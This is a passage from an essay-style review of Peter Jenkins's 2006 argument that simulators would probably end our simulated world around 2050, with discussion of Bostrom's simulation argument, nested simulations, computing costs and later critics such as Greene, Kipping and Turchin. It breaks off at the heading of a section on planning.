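# Peter Jenkins's argument that simulators would end simulations whose inhabitants begin to simulate

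## The simulation argument and Bostrom's remark about termination

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation run by somebody outside it. Much of the academic debate about it starts from a short paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated in 2001 and published in 2003. He suggested there, in a parenthesis, that the simulators might end the simulation if our civilization required too much computing power. Peter S. Jenkins developed a related idea at greater length in 2006. He argued that we very probably live in a simulation of history, and that its makers are likely to end it when the technology for making such simulations becomes widely available to us, around 2050. Both claims draw on Bostrom's paper.

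### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, begins with an assumption from the philosophy of mind called substrate independence. On this view, conscious experience depends on the structure of the computation, which silicon could carry out as well as neurons do. Bostrom needs only a fairly weak form of the view, namely that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to the individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He does not suppose that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a person in every situation. He takes the weak form as given, and anyone who thinks that consciousness requires biology can reject the argument at this point. David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book on virtual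 worlds, objects to treating such a contestable premise as background. He would list the impossibility of conscious simulated people among the possible conclusions.

The other ingredient is computing power. A posthuman civilization, in Bostrom's sense, has acquired most of the technology that is physically possible, and it could turn whole planets into computers. One thing it might do with them is run ancestor simulations: simulations of its own past, or of variants of it, detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. By Bostrom's estimate one planet-sized computer could get through the entire mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its capacity. He concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

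- Almost all civilizations at our level die out before they become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The simulation argument is the argument for this three-way choice. The simulation hypothesis is only the last option, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. A few rich enthusiasts could run a great many simulations, so posthumans would run few only if nearly all of them lost the desire, or if their societies banned the practice and enforced the ban.

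Bostrom gets the three alternatives from a formula:

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations (and with members who have the means to do so), and N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs. The 1 stands for the original, unsimulated population. If an average civilization contains H people before its posthuman stage, and each ancestor simulation also contains H, then there are f_P·f_I·N_I·H simulated people for every H unsimulated ones, and H cancels out of the fraction.

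Suppose there is one civilization at the basement level, the unsimulated level of reality whose computers ultimately run every simulation. If it becomes posthuman, is interested in ancestor simulations and runs 1,000 of them, then f_P and f_I are both 1, N_I is 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If there are instead 10,000 basement civilizations, of which one in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested and runs 1,000 simulations, then f_P·f_I·N_I drops to 0.1 and f_sim to one in eleven. But Bostrom expects N_I to be vastly larger than 1,000, so f_P or f_I would have to be tiny to keep f_sim low.

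The formula works here only if f_P counts unsimulated civilizations. Bostrom defines f_P over "all human-level technological civilizations", without specifying whether simulated ones are included, and the difference matters a good deal for termination. If the lone basement civilization ends all 1,000 of its simulations before anyone in them becomes posthuman, and f_P covers all 1,001 civilizations, then f_P is 1/1,001 and the formula yields 1,000/2,001, just under half. The true fraction is still 1,000/1,001. The calculation is wrong because it counts the simulated civilizations a second time, as part of the unsimulated population. Someone who made this mistake might think that frequent termination is a form of early extinction and so makes it less likely that we are simulated, which does not follow. Chalmers avoids the mistake by phrasing the extinction and lack-of-interest alternatives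 as claims about unsimulated beings. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) also avoid it in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, where they derive a formula of the same form by starting from the number of individuals in the real world.

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, found a separate fault: the formula goes wrong when civilizations that run simulations have much smaller early populations than civilizations that do not. Suppose one unsimulated civilization dies out after 100 trillion people have lived in it, while another becomes posthuman after 100 billion and runs 1,000 ancestor simulations. The formula puts the simulated fraction of all people at 500/501, but the true fraction is slightly under half. They propose two repairs. The first is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. They show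 that the three-way conclusion survives a difference of up to a millionfold, because the number of possible simulations is far larger. The second is to compare only people at our own point in history, for example people born equally far in time from the first fast computer chips.

### From a fraction to a credence

Even a correct value for f_sim does not by itself determine what any particular person should believe, so Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated. Then your credence, or degree of belief, that you live in a simulation should be x, written Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x. Bostrom compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If x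 per cent of people carry it and you have never had your genes sequenced, you should be x per cent confident that you carry it, however different your life is from theirs. The principle covers only uncertainty about which person you are, and does not justify spreading belief evenly over rival theories of the world.

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, was willing to accept the argument only up to this step. He distinguished four readings of the principle and judged two of them false. He argued that a third does not entail Bostrom's conclusion, and that the fourth entails it only with an extra hypothesis that we have no reason to believe.

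Some philosophers hold that really seeing a table is better evidence than having an experience exactly like it. If so, and if simulated tables are not real ones, unsimulated people have evidence that their simulated counterparts lack, and indifference between the two groups seems unwarranted. Chalmers responds with a case in which a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, picked at random, have been given a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You then see a cat. Even if you are one of the sober half, you should be only 50% confident that the cat is there. That seems right, and it is enough to defend a modest form of the indifference principle, which says that you should match your credence to the fraction unless you have a special reason not to.

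Bostrom and Kulczycki describe one such special reason, which involves termination, the permanent ending of a simulation by its simulators. In their example, we know that every civilization that creates ancestor simulations does so within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor. We also know that these civilizations terminate any simulation whose inhabitants have not done the same within a few years. Because we built such a processor decades ago and still cannot run an ancestor simulation, our continued existence would be evidence that we are not in one. Nobody knows that the example's two assumptions are true, but it shows that beliefs about when simulators terminate simulations can change the odds that we are simulated.

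### Computers inside computers

Nothing so far requires more than one layer of simulation. But simulated people might become posthuman and build powerful computers inside their simulated world. Bostrom compares these computers to virtual machines, which are computers that exist as programs on other computers. His example was the virtual machine inside a desktop computer that ran small Java programs from web pages. A virtual machine can run a second one, which can run a third, and so on for as many steps as memory and speed allow. The physical computer at the bottom still does all the computation.

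A nested simulation is one that simulated people run on such a computer. Anthony Brueckner criticised the idea that simulated people could create conscious people in this way, and Bostrom (2009) defended it in *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*. A simulated programmer who runs the right program starts a real computation on the underlying computers, whereas a person who only dreams of writing it creates nobody. If substrate independence holds for one layer, it is hard to see why it should fail at the next.

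If nesting is possible, our simulators may themselves be simulated, and so may theirs. (Bostrom adds that running ancestor simulations ourselves would be strong evidence that we live in one, but Thomas (2024) disputes this reasoning in *Simulation Expectation*.) If each of the 1,000 simulated civilizations in the earlier example ran 1,000 simulations of its own, there would be a million more civilizations, all using the basement computers' resources. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard model such a hierarchy as a geometric series, in which each level's population is a fixed multiple of the population of the level simulating it.

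### The parenthesis

Bostrom makes his remark about termination just after allowing that there may be room for a large number of levels of reality. One consideration against this, he says, is that the simulators at the basement level would need a very large amount of computing power. "Simulating even a single posthuman civilization might be prohibitively expensive," he writes. If so, we should expect termination "when we are about to become posthuman". The remark is three sentences long, in brackets, and he doesn't estimate the computing power needed or give a date. Nearly the same words appear in Bostrom (2001), *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, the draft that he put online before publication.

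Simulating a posthuman civilization could take far more computing power than simulating all of human history, because of its computers. Simulators can leave out most of the physical world's detail, filling in a distant star or a microscope slide only as far as someone looks. They cannot do this so easily with a computer, because its users rely on its hidden workings and can check the results, so Bostrom thinks a simulation may have to track every computer down to its individual logic elements. This takes little computing power at present, but he observes in a footnote that simulating our machines might eventually take more than simulating our brains, and a posthuman civilization would own machines the size of planets.

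On Bostrom's account, nested simulations are one heavy use of computing power among others, so a posthuman civilization that never simulated anybody could still need too much computing power to keep running. Jenkins ties termination more narrowly to the spread of simulation technology. Bostrom also infers termination directly from the demand for computing power, although simulators who were short of it might find other ways to use less.

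He returns to the thought later, when he considers which of his three alternatives we should hope for. The simulation hypothesis has some appeal, since its truth would make early extinction less likely. But if limits on computing make it likely that simulators terminate a simulation before it reaches the posthuman level, Bostrom says, then our best hope is that posthuman civilizations hardly ever run ancestor simulations. The implied reasoning is that if nearly all civilizations die out early, we probably will too, and if we are simulated, our simulators will probably end the simulation before we become posthuman. Only a general lack of interest in ancestor simulations leaves us a good chance of reaching that level. Bostrom spelled out the drawback in the 2001 draft, which is that practically no posthuman civilization would then contain wealthy individuals with human-like motives who were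 free to act on them.

Both statements are conditional. Bostrom asserts neither that a posthuman civilization would take too many resources to simulate nor that we are simulated. He ends the 2003 paper by recommending that we divide our credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. On *The Simulation Argument*, the website where he collects the debate, he writes that we lack grounds for eliminating any of them. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 paper of Bostrom's for a probability of around 20% that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) speaks of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number. The conditions reduce the risk quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the simulation hypothesis has a probability of one third, that there is an even chance that a posthuman civilization would take too many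 resources to simulate, and that our simulators would then certainly terminate us. The probability of ending this way is one in six, and any doubt about the simulators' response lowers it further.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed events that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His list of sudden extinctions, ranked roughly by probability as a basis for discussion, places "We're living in a simulation and it gets shut down" third, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear holocaust, and just ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. He writes that our own actions or factors unrelated to us might prompt the decision to shut the simulation down, but he does not mention computing power in the entry. Later in the paper, he names shutdown as one of the few significant risks that do not come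 from human activities, but adds that on some versions our activities would prompt it, and for those versions he cites his paper on the simulation argument. The 2002 listing therefore lends no independent support to the idea that simulators would end a simulation to save computing power.

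## Jenkins's case for an end around 2050

Bostrom left it open whether we live in a simulation and whether simulators could afford to keep a posthuman civilization running. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, took a position on the first question and put a date on the end. A lawyer affiliated with Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, he published the twenty-page article in the *Journal of Futures Studies*. His argument runs as follows:

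1. A future society will very likely have the technology to create large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations.
2. It will very likely have motives for creating them.
3. It will very likely overcome any ethical and legal obstacles.
4. So it is highly probable that we are a form of artificial intelligence living in one of these simulations.
5. Simulators will want to avoid "stacking", Jenkins's word for simulations within simulations.
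6. So they will probably end each simulation at the point in history when the technology for making them first became widely available, which he estimates at 2050.
7. So long-range planning beyond that date is futile.

The opening steps rule out Bostrom's other two alternatives. If a society like ours will have the technology, it does not go extinct first. If it also has motives to run the simulations and gets past the obstacles, neither lack of interest nor an effective ban prevents them. Bostrom thinks we have no grounds for eliminating either alternative, so any justification for Jenkins's greater confidence must come from these steps.

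The future society that makes historical simulations in large numbers need not be ours. Jenkins can therefore assume such a society and still conclude that our world will probably end at about the time when we could start making these simulations. If we live in a simulation, the future society is the simulators' own, and it is in the future only relative to the period they are simulating. Our progress in computing is then evidence about their history, provided that their simulation follows that history in this respect. Jenkins's date also depends on this assumption.

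Jenkins's trigger for termination also differs from Bostrom's. Bostrom expected a simulation to end when its civilization was about to become posthuman. Jenkins requires only that one technology be in wide use, which could happen long before a civilization had turned a planet into a computer. Because this could happen earlier, he can name a date within the lifetimes of many people now living, and from that date he draws a practical conclusion about planning that Bostrom did not.

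### Motives, ethics and law

Jenkins announced the paper in October 2006 on Humanist, an email list for humanities computing. Williams (2006) reproduced the announcement in a reply, *ethical & legal issues of historical simulation*. In the announcement, Jenkins names four uses for historical simulations around the middle of this century: reflective nostalgia (longing for the past without trying to restore it), research into history, trials of new kinds of artificial intelligence, and keeping a backup of civilization in dangerous times. His keywords for the paper include massively multiplayer online role-playing games, whose players already spend a great deal of time in invented worlds. These games show a strong demand for simulated settings, but they are weaker evidence that people would create conscious beings to fill them, since the characters in present games feel nothing.

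Jenkins approaches the ethical question through the ethics of clinical research. The comparison fits because a historical simulation would be an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's informed consent before enrolling the patient in a trial. Simulators could not get consent from people who did not yet exist, and by Jenkins's own account they would have to hide the simulation from those people afterwards. Protections for research subjects also became much stricter over the second half of the twentieth century, and if that trend continued, simulators would face even stricter rules. They would need a justification that the rules accept (perhaps that most simulated lives are worth living), or they would have to deny that the rules cover simulated people.

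The legal obstacle may be easier to overcome, or at least evade. A ban would have to stop everyone with a suitable computer, which gets harder as the technology spreads. Jenkins's argument also doesn't require a whole society to approve of simulations, since a few people who ignored the law could run enough of them to make simulated people the majority.

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene doubts that trends in our research ethics can predict the morals of posthumans. He cites Jenkins's discussion of those trends while answering the suggestion that our simulators might feel morally bound to move us to some paradise when they ended the simulation. Greene replies that moral beliefs differ widely even now, and that such trends are unlikely to be reliable enough to rule out the risk of termination. He adds that it is extraordinarily difficult to say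 whether creating our world would even be permissible. The question involves the problem of evil (how a good creator could allow so much suffering) and the non-identity problem (whether an act can wrong somebody who would not otherwise have existed).

Greene raises this doubt against people who hope for mercy, but it applies equally to Jenkins's third step. If we cannot tell whether simulators would think it wrong to end us, we can hardly be confident that they would think it right to create us. Jenkins can partly answer this because he expects people to use these simulations around mid-century, and the morals of people a few decades away are much safer to predict than those of posthumans. But this answer works only if our simulators live near the start of the period in which such simulations are possible, and they could live at any later time.

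### Why wide availability?

Jenkins's abstract does not explain why simulators would object to stacking. The obvious reason is Bostrom's, that the computers at the basement level would have to run the nested simulations too. Jenkins gives another reason in the paper's conclusion, which is quoted in a September 2006 blog post, *Best Abstract I Have Read Today*. He argues that if the simulated period already has simulation technology, it becomes hard to keep the inhabitants unaware that they live in a simulation, and that if they knew, their behavior "would not be genuine" and the simulation would fail in its basic purpose.

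Both reasons seem to justify stopping earlier than he proposes. Stacking begins with the first nested simulation, and Greene considers simulators who program their simulations to end before the inhabitants switch on any of their own. The passage about awareness also concerns a period when the technology exists, whether or not many people have it. Wide availability is the natural stopping point only if simulators can tolerate a few nested simulations but not many, which is a reasonable guess. A few institutions might run only a few simulations, but the technology could eventually become so trivial, as Greene remarks in another context, that individuals could decide for themselves to use it.

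The gap between first use and wide availability could be long. Suppose that the first historical simulation takes a machine a thousand times as powerful as those most people can afford, and that computing power at a given price doubles every two years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the gap would be about twenty years. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests a shorter gap. It predicts that the thresholds that might prompt termination will probably be reached almost together, sometime in the 21st century, because progress is accelerating.

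A deeper problem with the appeal to genuine behavior is that a faithful simulation of our period has to contain people who suspect they are simulated. In the unsimulated original, people would have seen the same technology coming and could have reasoned the same way. If suspicion alone could spoil a simulation, Jenkins's paper ought to do so, since it tells readers that they are very probably simulated. The blog post jokes about this, asking whether it is ethical to publish a paper that may hasten the end of the world by raising awareness. Greene makes a similar point about philosophical theorizing in general, which he says would also occur in unsimulated reality.

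In *Are we really simulating AI?*, posted on the Humanist list, Lachance (2006) accepted that simulators might avoid stacking so as not to crash the system, but found the demand for genuineness puzzling. He thought a worthy simulation would leave its inhabitants room to discuss what they are. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* treats such philosophizing as probably inevitable and so unlikely to cause termination. Our world has survived about twenty years of this discussion, but that is only weak evidence that simulators tolerate it, because nobody survives in the simulations where they did not. Proof that we are simulated would be more disruptive than suspicion, but having the technology to run simulations does not prove it, because the first people to have that technology were not simulated.

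### Whether the four uses call for an end

Simulators who want to avoid stacking must still weigh its drawbacks against what they would gain by continuing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* notes that few tasks would need a simulation to last as long as a real universe, so we should expect most simulations to end at some point. But this does not show that the task would be finished when simulation technology spreads.

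Historical research fits Jenkins's conclusion best. In Greene's example, researchers studying what caused the First World War run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends. With so many running, any extra computation in each one adds up, so the researchers have a strong reason to cut each one short. But they could stop most of these simulations in the 1920s, once they had their answer. A simulation still running in our century is presumably meant to answer a question about our century, which might well be how simulation technology changes a society. To answer that, the researchers would have to let the inhabitants have the technology.

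Simulators motivated by nostalgia would have less reason to stop at that point. Someone in 2150 might be as fond of the 2060s as of the 1990s, and would end the simulation when they lost interest or ran out of money. Simulators testing a new form of artificial intelligence would stop when they had learned enough. If the simulated people are the intelligences being tested, the most informative part of the test may be what they do with a powerful new technology.

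Simulators would have a reason not to end a simulation they made as a backup, to preserve a civilization in case the original perishes. Ending it permanently would destroy what they wanted to keep. They could store its state and restart it later, but that would be a pause, which the inhabitants would not notice. A useful backup must also be fairly up to date. If people around 2050 made a backup of their own civilization, its inhabitants would have simulation technology from the start, so under Jenkins's rule the backup would end as soon as it began. Simulators who wanted to limit stacking in a backup would need another method.

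How much these differences matter to us depends on how many simulated people live in each kind of simulation. Greene notes that research into what would have happened under other conditions needs a vast number of simulations, while entertainment needs only one or a few. He concludes that we should initially assume we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in an entertainment simulation. This supports Jenkins's argument, since researchers have the better reason to end their simulations. But entertainment with millions of customers could produce just as many simulations, even if each customer wanted only one.

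### The date

Jenkins lists Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, among the paper's keywords. Dates projected from such a trend depend heavily on the assumptions used. If computing power doubles every two years, it doubles 22 times between 2006 and 2050, which multiplies it by about four million. If simulating history needs a thousand times more computing power than that, the date moves to about 2070. If each doubling takes three years, the original 22 doublings last until 2072, and with both changes the date is 2102. Uncertainty on this scale is realistic, since Bostrom's rough estimate of the computation needed to simulate human history spans a factor of a thousand. Even with fast enough computers, people would still need to know how to simulate a conscious brain.

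Using our own trends to date the simulators' decision to stop requires further assumptions. Jenkins places the end at the point when the technology "first became widely available", and the past tense suggests a date in the simulators' history. If they fix the stopping date in advance from their own records, we can infer it from our trends only if our history keeps pace with theirs, which Jenkins does not require. Snyder, in an essay on ancestor simulations in science fiction, cites him for the point that a simulation of the past need not be historically accurate. A simulated history that diverged from the original could be decades ahead or behind in computing. Alternatively, the simulators may watch for the technology and stop whenever it appears. Our own progress would then be the right guide, but the date would not be fixed, and a delay in the technology would postpone the end.

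If 2050 passes without incident, this will be weak evidence against Jenkins's trigger unless simulation technology has become widespread by then. Even if it has, what survivors should conclude depends heavily on how uniformly simulators behave. Suppose there is one unsimulated history and 1,000 simulations of it. If the simulators end every simulation when the technology spreads, everyone alive afterwards is unsimulated, and survivors who knew the simulators did this could be certain that they were unsimulated. If the simulators end only nine in ten, 100 simulations continue alongside the original, and survivors should be about 99% confident that they are simulated, assuming equal populations.

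### First readers

Many of the first readers took the paper as a curiosity. Williams, a science fiction author, suspected "a dose of 'modest proposal'", a reference to Jonathan Swift's satirical essay proposing that the Irish poor sell their children as food. The paper also reminded her of Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels, and of the novels' explanation for Earth's existence. Kinsella (2006), in *Don’t worry–you don’t exist*, also thought of Adams and filed the paper under "uhhhhh…. HO-kay". Kirschenbaum (2006), in *ethical & legal issues of historical simulation?*, told the Humanist list not to miss it. *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* called the abstract nearly perfect, except that it does not accurately reflect the paper.

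Jenkins gave no sign of joking when he announced the article and asked for comments, but that does not rule out satire. More than a decade later, in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Greene called the article "an interesting paper" and treated its discussion of research ethics as a serious attempt at prediction.

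## Whether simulators would end, limit or allow nested simulations

Jenkins expects simulators to end a simulation rather than let its inhabitants run many simulations of their own. The obvious motive is to save computing power, and the figures in Bostrom's 2003 paper give a rough idea of how much those simulations could use.

### What a simulated computer costs

Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second for each brain. He gets roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all the thinking that humans have ever done. He puts a planet-sized computer at 10^42 operations a second. Suppose that simulated people build such a computer, and that the simulators have to reproduce it operation by operation. One second of its running time then costs 10^42 operations, at least a million times as much as the whole mental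 history of humankind. (His factors actually multiply out to about 10^34 to 10^37, so the ratio could be as low as 70,000, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Simulators with only one planet-sized computer could not run a simulated computer of the same size at full speed, even if they used theirs for nothing else. Each simulated operation takes more than one physical operation, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think two would be a good result even for an advanced civilization.

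Jenkins argues that simulators would end a simulation long before its inhabitants built planet-sized computers, so a smaller machine is a better test of his argument. Counting in person-years avoids guessing how much computation a brain needs. On the figures above, human history amounts to about five trillion person-years. A machine that could replay it in one year would do five trillion person-years of thinking, while the roughly eight billion people now alive do eight billion a year. The simulators would need about 600 times as much computing to reproduce that one machine as to simulate every living brain. A machine that simulated eight billion people at normal speed would only double the load. The burden therefore depends on how fast the machines are and how many people have them, and it could become serious well before the posthuman stage.

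### Hanging and relevance

Greene argues that the demand for computing power would also keep growing unless somebody limited it. If you used your computer to simulate yourself working on that computer, the simulated computer would contain another simulation, which would contain another, and the program would never finish. He calls this the hanging problem. Ancestor simulations need not contain exact copies of the machine that runs them, but they could multiply in a similar way. If every civilization ran 1,000 complete histories, at 10^36 operations each, a planet-sized computer could get through about two levels in a second, the first 1,000 histories and the million nested within them. In a year, it would manage only two more levels.

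Programmers today usually terminate a program that loops forever or uses up the machine's resources. Simulators could instead write a program that modifies itself to avoid these problems. Programmers rarely do this now because stopping and restarting is simpler and safer, but Greene admits that advanced programmers might not share that preference. His main objection to modification is the relevance problem. Researchers who want to know what would have happened under different conditions need simulated people and physical laws that behave realistically. If they alter the physics so that simulation computers fail, or alter the people so that nobody wants to build one, the results may no longer bear on their question.

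The hanging problem does not quite hold as a point of logic. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, treats a universe as a computer and its surroundings, and asks whether the computer could calculate the future state of the whole universe, itself included. He proves that it could do so in finite time, assuming that some program can calculate how the universe evolves and that the computer can run any program. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program operate on its own code. But the answer always comes late. Calculating the state of the universe one hour ahead, for example, takes more than an hour. If the answer were ready on time, the computer's memory at that moment would have to hold a full description of itself and everything else, which would be longer than the memory's own contents.

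So exact self-simulation causes delay but need not make the program hang. This does little to reassure simulators worried about computing resources, because Wolpert assumes that the computer can always obtain more memory and does not ask whether our physics permits such a machine. The Santa Fe Institute's article on his work, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), stresses that deeper levels need not be computationally weaker and that infinite chains of simulations are consistent. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard hold that each level has less computing power than the one running it, so the number of levels must be finite. These positions are mostly compatible, because Wolpert's result concerns what a level could compute given unlimited time and memory, while theirs concerns what it can do with a finite supply of energy, which is all that a simulator worried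 about resources would have.

### Slowing, capping and faking

Instead of ending the simulation, the simulators could let it slow down. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that the inhabitants would not notice, because their clocks and brains would slow equally. The simulators would do the same total work over a longer period. If they gave the simulation a millionth of a planet-sized computer, and each simulated operation took two physical ones, simulating one second of a planet-sized computer's operation would take about 23 days, and few research projects could wait that long. The inhabitants would also face a hidden danger, since civilizations closer to the basement level could rise and fall during one simulated lifetime.

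Simulators could also cap the power of simulated computers and let the simulation continue, which would take relatively little extra computation. Another century with ten billion people would add one trillion person-years to the five trillion already simulated. If chips stopped improving, the inhabitants would probably attribute this to the laws of nature. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, observes that the physics we know may be peculiar to our simulation, in which case we have nothing to compare it with.

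The relevance problem applies to caps, but it affects some simulations more than others. A cap would ruin a study of how powerful computers change society, but it would do much less harm to a simulation run for nostalgia.

Simulators might try to save computation by faking the output of nested simulations, since the people running one would examine only a tiny part of it, but even a small output can take a great deal of work to get right. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard compare the problem to solving chess, which is hard even though a game has only three possible results. Inventing a history that stood up to any test its users chose might require much of the computation that the fake was meant to avoid. The simulators could instead intercept the nested simulation and run it directly on their own machines. That would stop the overhead from multiplying at every level, but they would still have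 to simulate the nested people.

### A fixed number of levels

Simulators might allow some nesting and stop it at a set depth. Greene replies that we could not know how many levels they permit, or whether ours is the last. The simulators might even prefer to use all their computing power on simulations without nesting. He thinks the risk of them ending our simulation would remain substantial unless they permitted a very large number of nested simulations.

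Kipping's model suggests that allowing more levels would do little to reduce the chance that we are on the last one. In the model, a basement civilization runs λ simulations, and a fraction p of the simulated civilizations each run λ more, down to a maximum depth. If pλ is large, about 1 − 1/(pλ) of all realities are on the last level. With 1,000 simulations per civilization and one simulated civilization in ten going on to simulate, the share is 99%. Adding a level does not lower this share, because the realities on the new last level outnumber those on all earlier levels combined. If our simulators follow such a scheme, we are probably on the last level.

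Kipping supposes that the computing power available to each reality shrinks with depth, so civilizations on the last level cannot simulate conscious beings, and nobody would have to terminate them for trying. He does not discuss termination, however, or give figures for the computing power needed. He also considers a puzzle raised by the physicist Sean Carroll, that the simulation argument starts by assuming such simulations are possible, yet seems to imply that we live in a world where they are not. Kipping answers that people on the last level could still make very detailed simulations without conscious beings, and might reasonably take these as a sign that conscious ones are possible.

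His best-known conclusion, that we are slightly more likely than not to be unsimulated, follows from giving even prior odds to the hypotheses that civilizations do and do not produce such simulations. Different odds would give a different answer, however much computing power the simulations required.

### Why single out simulation?

Greene responds to what he calls the "bad company" objection. Every powerful technology adds to the simulators' computing load, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets, so if the load is what matters, it seems arbitrary to worry about simulations in particular. Greene accepts that other technologies may carry some risk, but thinks it is of a different kind. A giant computer that proves theorems needs a bounded amount of computation, which the simulators could in principle predict. Ancestor simulations can contain further ancestor simulations,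 so the computation they need has no bound unless someone intervenes.

If the simulators reproduce a simulated computer operation by operation, the computing power they need depends on its hardware. A machine that performs 10^42 operations a second takes as much computing power to simulate when it is proving theorems as when it is running ancestor simulations. Everything nested inside it must share that capacity, so the deeper levels get slower or coarser while the load on the basement-level computers stays the same. Demand grows without limit only if the simulators insist on running every level at full speed, or if the inhabitants keep building computers. The inhabitants might build them for any purpose, although a civilization that enjoys running simulations would have an extra reason.

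Even a bounded demand for computing can exceed what simulators are willing to supply. Alexey Turchin and three co-authors, in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, give the example of the Bitcoin network, which they put at about 10^23 operations a second in 2019 and which simulators could not easily approximate. That is about an eighth of what all living human brains require at the lower of Bostrom's estimates for the brain, and about one part in 8,000 at the higher. On computing demand alone, the general growth of computing therefore looks more likely than simulation technology to lead simulators to end a simulation, which favors Bostrom's version of the risk over Jenkins's.

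In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris offers a reason for simulators to single out nesting. Simulators who suspect that they are themselves simulated may fear a "back-breaking" simulation, one that finally exceeds the basement's capacity and brings down everything that depends on it. This fear would give them a motive to terminate any simulation whose inhabitants began to simulate, even if their own computers could cope. Discovering a more efficient method would not fully reassure them, because they would learn about the resources in their own world, not those of the basement. The fear is reasonable if busy computers take more resources to simulate than idle ones, but then it should extend to other heavy uses of computers.

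### Tall and flat hierarchies

Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, by contrast describes a tall hierarchy in which nesting is common. If most people are simulated, Torres reasons, then our simulators probably are too, and so are theirs. Since each simulation runs several others, most simulations are far from the basement. Each one depends on every level beneath it, so its inhabitants are exposed to all of those levels' risks. Our simulation could end without anyone deciding to end it, for example if a war several levels closer to the basement destroyed the building that houses the computer. If each level had an independent 1% chance of failing in one of our centuries, a world resting on ten levels would face a risk of about 10% per century, and one resting on a hundred levels about 63%.

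The risk that builds up in a simulated century depends on how fast the simulation runs. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* points out that simulated time often runs faster than the simulators' own, much as a reader gets through years of a novel's story in one night. The speed-up multiplies from level to level, so a deeply nested simulation might get through a long history before disaster struck at a level beneath it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's slowdown has the opposite effect. Both could happen in the same simulation, since simulators can run early history very quickly but may have to slow it down once the inhabitants build powerful computers.

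The absence of glitches in our world does not show that we are near the basement of the hierarchy. Harris accepts that glitches are more likely at deeper levels, but notes that the greater number of simulations there may make up for this. If each level has 1,000 times as many worlds as the one before, and half of the otherwise clean worlds at each new level develop visible glitches, the number of clean worlds still grows 500-fold per level.

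The more serious problem for Torres is the inference that if we are simulated, our simulators are too. If a single basement civilization ends all 1,000 of its simulations before their inhabitants can simulate anyone, 1,000 of the 1,001 civilizations are simulated, but the only one that runs simulations is not. The fact that most people are simulated therefore wouldn't show that most simulators are. Torres mentions the resources nesting requires as a reason to doubt a tall hierarchy, but does not consider that simulators might prevent nesting altogether for the same reason.

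Preventing nested simulations would also let simulators simulate far more people. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard show that if every level resembles the one running it, the simulated share of all people cannot exceed the efficiency of simulation, meaning the number of simulated operations per physical operation. They expect this to be under a half, because the simulated civilizations' own computers use so much of the available power. Simulators who keep their simulations from reaching that stage can run about a million human histories with the computation needed to simulate a planet-sized computer for one second. Even if only a small minority of simulators did so, most simulated people could be living in their simulations. This is a better reason to expect limits on nesting than any guess about what a typical simulator would want. It doesn't show that simulators would end these simulations, since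 capping the inhabitants' computers would save nearly as much computation.

### Simulations of the origin of AI

A cap would be least useful to simulators who wanted to study advanced artificial intelligence. Cirkovic (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, had already argued that points of contact between metaphysics, future studies and AI might reveal risks in advanced computing. Turchin and his co-authors think we may well be in a "singularity simulation", in which an advanced AI models how AIs like itself come into being. Soon after the simulated world produced a superintelligent AI, that AI would probably start running singularity simulations too, and the demand for computing would rise steeply.

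Such simulators would lose the most interesting data if they stopped before the AI appeared, and would need enormous computing power if they continued long afterwards. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* therefore predicts termination shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It allows for an exception if the new AI is benevolent, in which case the AI might merge with its creator. The paper ranks computing overload first among ten possible causes of termination because it "inevitably follows" from the setup of the simulation argument. That is too strong, because simulators could respond to overload by slowing the simulation, and those with other purposes could limit the power of the computers inside it. But the prediction is plausible for this kind of simulation, and it differs from Jenkins's on timing, since the end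 would come when one sufficiently capable AI existed, whether or not anybody else had the technology to simulate history.

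## What a risk of termination should change in our conduct

### Planning past the date

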